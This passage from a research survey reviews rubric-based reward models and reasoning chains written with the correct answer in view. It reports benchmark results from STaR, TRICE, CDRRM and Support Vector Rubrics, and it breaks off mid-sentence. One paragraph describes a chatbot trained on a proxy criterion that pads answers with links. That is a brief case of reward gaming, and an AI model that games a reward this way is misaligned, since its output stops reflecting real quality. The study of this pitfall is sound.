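Liu and colleagues used the results to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and one to judge with it. Together they averaged 70.1% on a range of preference benchmarks. The best earlier judge of similar size averaged 61.7%, and Qwen3-8B without this training averaged 57.7% when it did both jobs. Some of the 12-point gain over the original Qwen3-8B may come from distillation, since the training data came from stronger models. Gemini averaged 64.9% when judging directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini, which is better evidence that the rubrics themselves help.

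Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, argue that rubrics written in one step contain too much padding. They report that OpenRubrics has 35,600 examples, most with at least seven criteria. In their method, the teacher model Qwen3-235B first analyses each of the two replies on the dimensions relevant to the prompt, and must quote the passages that support its assessment. It then writes a short rubric from the differences between the two analyses, and a consistency filter follows.

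CDRRM used 3,000 examples to train an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer. An untrained judge of the same size averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks without rubrics. Its average rose to 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained on one-step examples, and to 85.8% with rubrics from CDRRM's writer. Training the judge on another 3,000 examples raised the average to 87.0%. Training the rubric writer on more data made little difference, as the average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000.

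CDRRM's rubric writer, unlike the one in OpenRubrics, takes both replies as input. In a worked example, a user wants an executive summary of a website, and one reply stops mid-sentence. The rubric begins by requiring a summary that isn't "cut off mid-sentence". Hardly anyone would write that rule without having seen the broken reply. The rubric writer may therefore have already decided which reply is worse, in which case the judge receives that decision through the rubric. This can make the judge more accurate, but it means the rubric wasn't fixed before the replies were compared.

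*Support Vector Rubrics* avoids this by choosing criteria from a shared bank on the basis of the prompt alone. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. The method has four steps:

1. A model looks at labelled pairs and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred reply, and a program merges them into a bank.
2. A judge compares the replies on each criterion i and gives a score zᵢ, which is positive if the criterion favours the first reply.
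3. Training fits a general weight wᵢ for each criterion and a relevance αᵢ(x) for each prompt, so that the preferred reply wins by a margin F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ.
4. For pairs with a small or negative margin, a model writes new losing replies that are plausible but worse, then proposes criteria that separate them from the preferred reply. The program drops criteria that are redundant or rarely useful.

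The experiment used three rounds and 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-annotated dataset. The main test was RubricBench, whose 1,147 pairs have superficial features that often mislead judges. The judge GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with six criteria from the bank, and 83.1% with rubrics that people wrote for each example.

When the same six criteria had equal weights, the score fell to 64.3%. Much of what the method learned about preferences is therefore in the numerical weights, which someone reading the criteria would not see. The bank helped little on three broader benchmarks, where the judge averaged 87.0% without it and 87.2% with it. On RewardBench's safety questions, the bank lowered the judge's accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8%.

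### Criteria that reverse the preference

In most of these datasets, every criterion supports the preferred reply. The exceptions are the reversed pairs described earlier, which Pitis and colleagues published as the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets. Their design draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all circumstances. Many preferences between replies are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question can depend on whether the user is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues think this partly explains why annotators sometimes agree on only about 65% of pairs.

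They built the datasets with GPT-4 Turbo:

1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and removed those with an explicitly correct answer. This left 42,000.
2. For each prompt, the model received six categories from a list of 40, such as humour or legal compliance, and wrote two specific criteria. It had to avoid direct opposites, so a criterion about conciseness could not be paired with one about detail.
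3. It wrote two good replies, each better under one of the criteria. An additional, unrelated criterion for each reply made the two look like the work of different models.
4. It checked that the prompt was complete, that both criteria were reasonable, that each clearly favoured the intended reply, and that both replies were good. The instructions warned that most proposals were invalid and told it to reject doubtful ones. About 32,000 pairs survived.
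5. It read each criterion with the prompt and both replies, and wrote a scenario of up to 100 words in which a user might send that prompt. The scenario had to imply the criterion without stating it.
6. It checked the scenarios, and Pitis and colleagues removed a pair entirely if either half failed.

For the pineapple essay, one scenario is about a student in a nutrition class and the other is about a student entering a business competition. The final datasets have 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair has two criteria and two scenarios, which makes more than 20,000 examples of each kind. The researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the intended labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

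In these datasets, the model wrote the criteria before the replies, so there is little doubt about why each reply should win, but it wrote the scenarios backward from a known preferred reply. Scenarios are also harder to use. GPT-4 Turbo was 74.8% accurate with scenarios and 90.1% with criteria.

Pitis and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on one criterion and one scenario chosen at random from each pair, along with 13,333 ordinary UltraFeedback examples. Because the choice was random, either reply was equally likely to be preferred, so the model had to use the context even though its training data didn't include both directions of every pair.

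| Test, with context supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs, criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal pairs, scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Preference Bench | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The first two rows overstate the general improvement, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. Multifaceted Bench is more informative because other researchers made it, its context takes the form of system prompts, and a judge without the context performs at chance. Training also helped the model follow the instruction to prefer bad examples, but not enough. On Chatbot Arena, its agreement with the original labels fell only from 64.8% to 51.8%.

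The best evidence that reversal matters is a comparison with training on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection. Those examples also have criteria, but the criterion seldom changes which reply is better, and the untrained Mistral model scored 89.4% on the matching test set without seeing the criteria. Training on the examples raised accuracy on the reversed criteria only from 86.7% to 90.8%, and lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. Attaching a criterion to each pair therefore helped much less than making the better reply depend on it.

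### What a consistency filter establishes

The consistency filters in OpenRubrics and CDRRM would pass all three criteria suggested earlier for the ibuprofen pair, which were that the user wants sources, a full explanation or clear warnings. A better judge would pass them too, because each one favours B. Passing the filter shows at most that a criterion is sufficient to recover the label, not that it caused the preference, because the filter compares each candidate criterion with the label and never with the other candidates.

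If the judge would have chosen B without the rubric, the rubric may not even be sufficient to produce that choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the right reply 64.9% of the time on the OpenRubrics benchmarks without any rubric. If the training pairs are about as difficult and the model ignores irrelevant rubrics, roughly two-thirds of irrelevant rubrics would pass. Criterion-first synthesis guards against this by scoring replies with and without the criterion.

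Ranked lists have a similar problem. OpenRubrics accepts a rubric if the judge gets at least half of the comparisons right. Four ranked replies give six comparisons, and a judge guessing at random would get three or more right 66% of the time. The pipeline then drops the comparisons the judge got wrong, so every remaining example looks consistent with its rubric.

An experiment in *CDRRM* also raises doubt about how much a trained judge relies on its rubric. Liu and colleagues randomly removed up to three criteria per example from existing rubric data and retrained the reward model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. They conclude that many criteria were redundant, but accuracy would also change little if the reward model made little use of the rubrics. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a rubric that favours the other reply.

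A criterion can also pass by giving the answer away. Pitis and colleagues analyse this with an upper bound on the error of a reward model that first infers the context and then judges:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Here Δ is the true difference in value between the replies, c is the real context, ĉ is the inferred context, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of the difference. The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the real context. The second is the change in its estimate from using the inferred context instead. Pitis and colleagues consider the extreme case where the context reads "The preferred response is [y]". Judging then becomes trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as finding the best reply. Such a context would pass any consistency filter. OpenRubrics rules out the crudest versions by banning topic-specific details from its rubrics,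 but a general principle can still point to one reply.

In their experiment on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 wrote a context for each of 1,000 pairs, either from the prompt and replies alone or with the user's vote as well. The trained Mistral model predicted 77.2% of the votes without a context, 78.1% with a context written without the vote, and 90.9% with a context written from the vote. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on GPT-4 seeing the vote, which would not be available for a new pair. Some of the contexts written from the vote may describe what the user really wanted, and others may just hint at the winner, but the accuracy figure does not show which.

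Testing criteria on new pairs, as Findeis and colleagues did with AlpacaEval, exposes explanations that fit only one example, but it doesn't separate features that usually occur together. If longer replies in a dataset also tend to cite more sources, a principle about length and a principle about sources will both predict new labels. Findeis and colleagues say that their method does not show causality and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

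Two sets of criteria can be almost equally accurate but fail on largely different examples. On RubricBench, the criteria from *Support Vector Rubrics* scored 82.8% and the human-written rubrics scored 83.1%, but they chose different winners on 26.8% of the pairs. That is close to the 28.3% we would expect if their errors were unrelated.

In one case, a user wanted a short email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and ranked a reply with unrequested details higher, while the automatic criteria correctly ranked the shorter one higher. In another case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The automatic criteria ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text, apparently because no criterion covered whether the reply had done the task.

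### Does the criterion have to be the cause?

Criteria that merely predict the label can be defended on the grounds that someone ranking new replies needs a standard that picks the right ones, and the annotator's original thoughts may not matter. The bank from *Support Vector Rubrics* was built with one judge but also worked with four others, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4% on RubricBench without retraining. Constitutions written by GPT-4o partly transferred to Anthropic's Claude models. The original cause of a label may also be impossible to recover, since annotators can be wrong about their own reasons, as Wu's experiment showed.

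For some kinds of auditing, too, a rule only needs to predict the annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues found that some constitutions for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant replies. The annotators probably did not follow such a rule deliberately, but a model trained on their choices could still learn it, so a developer has reason to investigate it either way.

The defence is even stronger when the aim is to teach a model to follow criteria. If B has the better evidence, a model can learn from the criterion "The user wants evidence" that B is the better reply for such a user, even if the person who voted for B had a different reason. The criterion then works like a constraint written for a finished response, which only has to be true of that response. The reversal datasets can therefore teach something useful about preferences that no real user expressed. This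 defence does not justify a dataset in which every criterion favours the reply that would have won anyway.

Training a chatbot with a reward model changes the replies that the reward model has to judge. Suppose that annotators preferred thorough answers, which also happened to have more links, and that the inferred criterion favors replies with more links. This criterion predicts the existing labels well, but a chatbot trained to satisfy it can add ten links to a two-sentence answer, and the correlation between links and thoroughness disappears. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested its criteria only on fixed pairs and acknowledges that the gains may not carry over to training a chatbot.

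Liu and colleagues trained a chatbot with OpenRubrics' judge, using DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The chatbot's IFEval score rose from 77.3% to 79.5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 13.5 points, but by only 5.1 after correction for length, which suggests that longer replies accounted for part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the gain was 1.6 points before correction for style and 10.3 after. Criteria inferred from labels can improve a chatbot, at least over one round of training on fixed pairs. Longer reinforcement learning would optimize the chatbot more strongly for any criterion that only correlates with quality.

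*CDRRM* describes its method as identifying the "causal factors" behind preferences, but comparing two finished replies can only show how they differ, not which difference caused the preference. RMBoost comes closer to an experiment because it deliberately changes chosen qualities of a reply. But a rewrite that makes an answer more complete usually also makes it longer, so a developer would need a second rewrite that adds length without content to learn whether annotators would reward completeness or length.

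## What happens when reasoning is written with the answer in view?

Most of the criteria and rubrics above are meant for a judge to read, but a model trained on chains of reasoning has to learn to write such chains itself. After training, it must write them without seeing the correct answers, even if the model that wrote the training chains could see those answers.

### Hints for failed problems

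Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out to teach a model to reason from questions and answers, with only a handful of worked solutions. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. For each question it gets wrong, the model sees the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes new reasoning that leads there.
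3. A script keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer and deletes the hints, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the result, and the improved model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the second step rationalization. They added it because a model that trains only on its own successes learns nothing from the problems it gets wrong, so it eventually stops improving.

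GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 60.0% on CommonsenseQA when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, 68.8% with the method but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question. Hints also sped up learning in arithmetic. GPT-J learned sums of several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it generally had to master short sums before it made progress on longer ones.

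On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. That result is weak evidence about the value of hinted reasoning, because such reasoning covered just 0.5% of the training problems.

Checking the final answer is a weak test of reasoning when a question has five options, since a guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found some chains of reasoning that mentioned facts related to the topic but gave no reason for the answer, and others that only asserted that the question implied the answer.

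### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out what reasoning a model should train on when the data contain only questions and answers. They treat the reasoning z as a hidden variable between the question x and the answer y. The chance of a correct answer is then a sum over everything the model might write:

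p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|z, x)

They assume that a chain leaves no doubt about its answer, so p(y|z, x) is 1 if z ends in y and 0 otherwise. The gradient that raises log p(y|x) is

E[ ∇ log p(z|x) ], with z drawn from p(z|x, y)

The model should therefore train on its own reasoning, conditional on that reasoning reaching the right answer. By Bayes' rule, this conditional distribution is p(z|x) restricted to the chains that end in y. A developer can sample from it by letting the model reason without the answer and then discarding the chains that don't end in y. If the prompt shows the answer, the samples come from a different distribution, q(z|x, y), which is what the model writes when asked to reach a given result.

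Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A model working without the answer might count the multiples and subtract, or notice that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Both methods give 40. If the model has already seen the answer, it might open with "There should be 40 of these" and then look for a calculation that gives 40. A student model trained on many such rationales learns to open with a number, but on a new question it has to guess that number.

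Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a mismatch in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, as do Peng and colleagues. The training chains come from P(reasoning | question, answer), while the deployed model has to use P(reasoning | question). The derivation qualifies this, because unaided reasoning that has passed a correctness filter also depends on the answer but contains only chains that the model could have produced without help. The problem comes from q, and a better q would reduce it.

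Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, stores one reasoning chain for each question. Only the prompt for the first chain may show the answer. At each training step, the current model attempts a batch of questions without seeing the answers, and any correct new chain replaces the stored one. The model then trains on the stored chains that are correct. A refinement also lowers the probability of the incorrect chains the model has just written.

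They had also tried keeping the hinted chains and correcting for the difference by weighting each correct chain in proportion to p(z|x)/q(z|x, y). Small mismatches multiply over a long chain, so short chains got most of the weight, and the models sometimes learned to write no reasoning at all. Careful tuning could prevent this, but then the model that saw the answer learned to imitate unaided reasoning almost to the end and insert the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, its text differed from unaided text by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer and by 42.5 nats from there on. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept these chains.

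The main experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and tuned only a learned prompt. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Unaided reasoning, correct chains only | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 72.8% |

STaR came last on both, but hints may not be the reason. The model trained many times on one fixed set of chains, which Phan and colleagues think it memorized, and STaR never produced a valid chain for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions.

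### Changing only the prompt

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write two sets of reasoning chains for the same mathematics problems. The prompt for the first set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the second also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. After dropping every chain with a wrong final answer, they kept the 935 problems that had a correct chain in both sets and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with identical settings.

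Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, before this training. It scored 95.1% after training on blind chains and 78.9% after training on answer-conditioned chains. Both later scores are averages over three training runs, and the 95% interval for the difference between them is 12.2 to 19.2 points. Every chain in both sets had already passed a correctness filter, so such a filter can't detect the problem.

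Length doesn't explain the result either. The answer-conditioned chains were shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the blind chains, but a student trained on blind chains cut to matching lengths still scored 95.0%.

| Test | Blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 98.1% | 84.1% |
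| MATH-500, level 3 | 98.4% | 83.5% |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 95.6% | 74.2% |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Minerva (graduate science and engineering) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-style) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The loss mostly grows with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 27 points on AIME, though the AIME figure comes from 60 problems. The loss on Minerva was only 10 points, even though its problems are hard.

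The student trained on answer-conditioned chains lost some accuracy on MATH-500 because it gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote chains about 29% longer than the other student's, although it had trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the student never having learned to work toward an answer it hadn't been given, so it kept writing without settling on one.

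This experiment exaggerates the harm hints do in ordinary practice. Qwen3-8B could already solve all 935 problems unaided, so it didn't need hints. Lee and colleagues also tried something closer to STaR, using hinted chains for the failed problems and blind chains for the rest. With 45.8% hinted chains in the mixture, Qwen3-8B scored 91.2%, against 95.2% with the blind chains alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, scored 90.7%, against 92.2%. The 4.0-point loss comes from one training run and the 1.5-point loss from two.

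Those losses still contrast with the gains in STaR, and a difference in model ability could explain why. GPT-J was a poor reasoner, and hints let it train on problems that would otherwise never have entered its training data. Qwen3-8B already scored near the maximum on MATH-500 and had little to gain from more problems, so the harm from bad chains could easily outweigh the benefit. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same hints to models across a wide range of ability.

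### Which part of the chain does the damage?

The harmful prompt contained both the answer and an instruction for the model to write reasoning that reached it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer and changing the instruction. When the new instruction was to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, recovering almost three-quarters of the loss. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

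Most of the harm therefore came from the request to reason toward the answer. Seeing the answer without that request seems to have lowered the score by a point or two. The exact figure is uncertain because the two neutral versions used a slightly different training setup. In that setup, a student trained on blind chains scored 96.2% in its only run. A developer who has to show the answer can use a derive-first instruction, but leaving the answer out works better and costs no more.

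Lee and colleagues then looked at where the correct answer first appears in each chain. It appeared in the first fifth for 47.4% of the answer-conditioned chains, 36.0% of the derive-first chains and 26.6% of the blind chains. Blind chains can also reach the answer early because a model may solve a problem quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking.

The students picked up some of this habit. On test problems that both students and the original model solved, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains stated its answer in the first fifth of the chain 45.2% of the time, against 35.8% for the other student. But the answer-conditioned student also writes longer chains, so a fifth of its chain contains more text. When the cutoff is a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrinks to between 2 and 4 percentage points.

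To test whether the early answers matter, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that state the answer early and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each group. The two groups contain different problems, so they also trained students on the blind chains for each group's problems.

| Problems | Blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned chain | 94.0% | 64.2% |
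| 497 without one | 94.8% | 86.2% |

The chains with early answers lowered scores far more than those without. The choice of problems doesn't explain this, because the blind students differed only slightly. After subtracting that difference, the gap between the two groups of answer-conditioned chains is 21.2 points in this run and 16.9 on average over three runs. The chains without an early answer still lowered scores by 8.6 points, so removing the others would only partly repair the data.

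The most striking variation removed only the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 harmful chains. The median cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the chain. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, even though a model that could see the answer had written all the remaining text. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training the student to state an answer before it has any basis for it. Deleting a different line from the same chains would be a useful control, since some of the improvement may come from disturbing the text.

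### Other models, code and multiple choice

Lee and colleagues repeated the main comparison on seven more models, each trained on its own chains. The second column of the table gives the increase, in percentage points, in early answers when the model can see the correct answer. The other columns give scores on MATH-500.

| Model | Increase in early answers | Before training | Blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
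|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% |

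The models that shifted most toward early answers also lost the most from training on the result. The correlation is 0.96, but with eight models its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Six of the eight models, all but Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, come from a single training run.

For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a predicted loss before testing the students. For Qwen3-1.7B, they predicted 24.4 points and observed 29.8. For the other three, they predicted 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5, and observed 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8. The fit doesn't cover extreme cases. Phi-4-reasoning had a larger increase than any model in the table, but they excluded it because both of its students collapsed to under 5%. Within the tested range, the measure is useful because a developer can compute it from a small sample of chains before paying for any training.

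DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6% to 82.4% even when trained on answer-conditioned chains. A developer who compared only those two figures would conclude that the data worked, without seeing that blind chains would have added 7 points.

Answer-conditioned chains also harm student models that didn't write them. When Qwen3-8B trained on chains from Llama-Nemotron-8B, it scored 94.0% with the blind chains and 79.2% with the answer-conditioned ones. With chains from GLM-Z1-9B, the scores were 93.0% and 82.8%. Results for Qwen3-1.7B trained on Qwen3-8B's chains varied too much to conclude much from them, with losses of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs.

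For code, Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 379 short programming problems with and without the reference solution in the prompt, and every solution passed its tests. On MBPP+, a benchmark of similar problems, students trained on the blind chains scored 68.3%, and those trained on the answer-conditioned chains scored 58.8%. On HumanEval+, the scores were 72.8% and 63.6%, but that gap is only 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. The chains show the same symptom as in mathematics, since the first fifth of the reasoning copied part of the reference solution word for word in 13.0% of the answer-conditioned chains and 1.3% of the blind ones.

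Lee and colleagues found no harm from answer-conditioned chains on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, the students scored 37.6% with blind chains and 40.2% with answer-conditioned ones. On MMLU, which covers knowledge in many subjects, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that choosing an option requires little derivation.

That may be true of much of MMLU, but it's less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps to work out. Before training, Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in this experiment, while Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for the same model. Lee and colleagues' setup may not have drawn out the model's full reasoning, which would make any damage to it hard to see.

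### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues studied chat data, where the fixed outcome is a whole reply and there is no single correct answer to check. They took user questions from LMArena, had Qwen3-Max prepare polished replies, and asked a model for reasoning that would lead to each reply. They proposed three measures of how strongly the reasoning R is anchored to the reply A, given the question Q.

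Lexical anchoring is the share of the reply's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) tf_A(w)

The sums run over the content words that appear in the reply but not in the question. tf counts how often a word occurs, and idf gives rarer words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is the reduction in uncertainty about the next token of the reasoning when the model can see the reply, averaged over positions t:

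A_traj = average of [ H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To save computation, Peng and colleagues estimate the average from five points in each chain.

Probabilistic anchoring is the extent to which the reasoning makes the reply easier to predict:

A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the reply, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. Good reasoning should make its conclusion more predictable, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale all three measures so that reasoning written without the reply scores 0.

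### Telling the model to hide the answer

One possible remedy is to forbid the model to reveal the reply in its reasoning. Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with two such instructions, the stronger of which threatens the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They also tested their own skeleton-based method.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
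| Hide the reply | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the reply, stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the reply slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring by about 5 points. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. Similarly, a model that must not reveal a reply has to keep track of what would reveal it.

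The evidence for this account is thin. With Qwen3-8B in place of Qwen3-4B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 and 50.4. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, and most of the rise disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalibrated that measure against reasoning written without the reply. They list direct tests of the account, such as measuring how much the model attends to the reply, but leave them to future work. The rise could also have a simpler explanation, since text that avoids certain words is easier to predict for a reader who knows which words they are. Whatever the explanation, the instruction to hide the reply did little to make the reasoning independent of it.

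Lee and colleagues' derive-first prompt also held the answer back until the end, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. But it asked for a fresh derivation as well, which gave the model something to do besides avoid the answer. The request for a derivation may be what helped, although no experiment has compared the two instructions on the same task.

### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has two stages. The model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a summary of what the step does but not its result ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning along the skeleton. The model can see the reply throughout, so details from it can still pass straight into the reasoning. Peng and colleagues state that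 their theoretical bound covers only what passes through the skeleton.

In a second version, called SSR-D, they fine-tune a large Qwen model to write in this format and use its output to train smaller students. With S for the skeleton, the student's loss is

L = −log p(S | Q, A) − log p(R | Q, A, S)

As written, this gives the student the reply as input too, so the mismatch that motivated the method remains. The student will have no reply to read when it answers real questions.

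The student models trained on 100,000 examples of each kind. ArenaHard tests models on open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests them on long conversations. GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025 are outside the training distribution.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
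| Hide the reply | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the reply, stronger wording | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

SSR-D beat the other kinds of training data on all four tests, but the untrained model scored even higher on the last two. The larger Qwen3-32B shows almost the same pattern. SSR-D raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 64.1 to 65.2, while every other kind of training data lowered it. Its AIME score fell from 73.3 to 59.2 with SSR-D and to 56.7 with neutral data. On these tests, the skeletons mainly reduced the losses caused by training.

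Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in AIME score, from 70.0 to 33.3, largely to reasoning written with the answer in view. Their experiment can't establish this, because no student in the comparison trained on reasoning written without the answer in view. They also acknowledge that the training data contained no mathematics at that level. Length may also matter. The chains in their anchoring analysis averaged under 400 tokens, while Qwen3-8B's unaided chains in Lee and colleagues' experiment ran to thousands. If the training chains were also under 400 tokens or so, the students may have learned to stop reasoning too early to solve olympiad problems. Lee and colleagues' AIME result is better evidence that visible answers cause harm, since both of their students trained on mathematics and only the prompt differed.

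Peng and colleagues compared backward and forward reasoning on ArenaHard, using 16,000 examples. Students trained on forward reasoning from Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher wrote three attempts and picked the best. Students trained on backward reasoning scored 44.0 when it was written with a neutral prompt, 48.2 with a skeleton and 55.1 with SSR-D. With Kimi 2.5 as the teacher, the order was nearly the same, and the neutral prompt scored 2.4 points below a single forward attempt.

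On open-ended chat, writing the reasoning with the reply in view seems to do little harm, and good skeletons may more than make up for it. This comparison is less controlled than Lee and colleagues', because the teacher's own attempts end in its own replies, while the backward data use the polished ones. Those better replies could hide some of the harm done by worse reasoning.

### Judges that learn to explain known verdicts

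The same problem arises for a judge that writes its reasoning before choosing between two replies, with the preference label as the answer. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B as a judge in several ways, using pairs from UltraFeedback. In one version, the judge reasoned without seeing the label, and they kept the reasoning that reached the right verdict. In another, a model that saw the label wrote an explanation for it, and the judge learned to produce the explanation followed by the verdict.

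On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the judge trained on its own unaided reasoning scored 67.4%, no better than before training. The judge trained on explanations of known verdicts matched the best reasoning judge, which scored 73.9% after DPO training to prefer reasoning that led to right verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones. The likely reason is that unaided reasoning yields training examples only for pairs the judge can already get right, whereas a model can write an explanation for any label. Zelikman and colleagues used hints for the same reason.

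The gain did not carry over to other data. On RewardBench, the judge trained on explanations fell below the original Llama model, while the DPO judge rose from 77.8% to 81.9%. Mahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. We would expect this from a judge that had learned which features tend to win in one dataset and how to write reasons for them, but Mahan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

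They think the judge learned to imitate text unlike its own, and on unfamiliar tasks wrote something different from what it had seen in training. Another of their results supports this: a judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, while a judge trained for one round on its own reasoning scored 68.6% and 77.3%. The researchers had filtered both sets of reasoning for right verdicts, so another model's reasoning can harm a judge even when it is written without hindsight. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B lost little from training on the blind chains of two other model families.

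The Chinese developer DeepSeek produced part of the training data for its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, through hinted sampling, in which the prompt told the judge which reply was best. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the resulting critiques tended to cut the evaluation short, especially on reasoning tasks. It took this as an argument for adding reinforcement learning, where the judge has to reach a verdict before it receives any reward.

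Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, use explanations to train the chatbot itself. An off-the-shelf model explains why the preferred reply y_w beat the rejected reply y_l, and the explanation r adds a term to the DPO loss:

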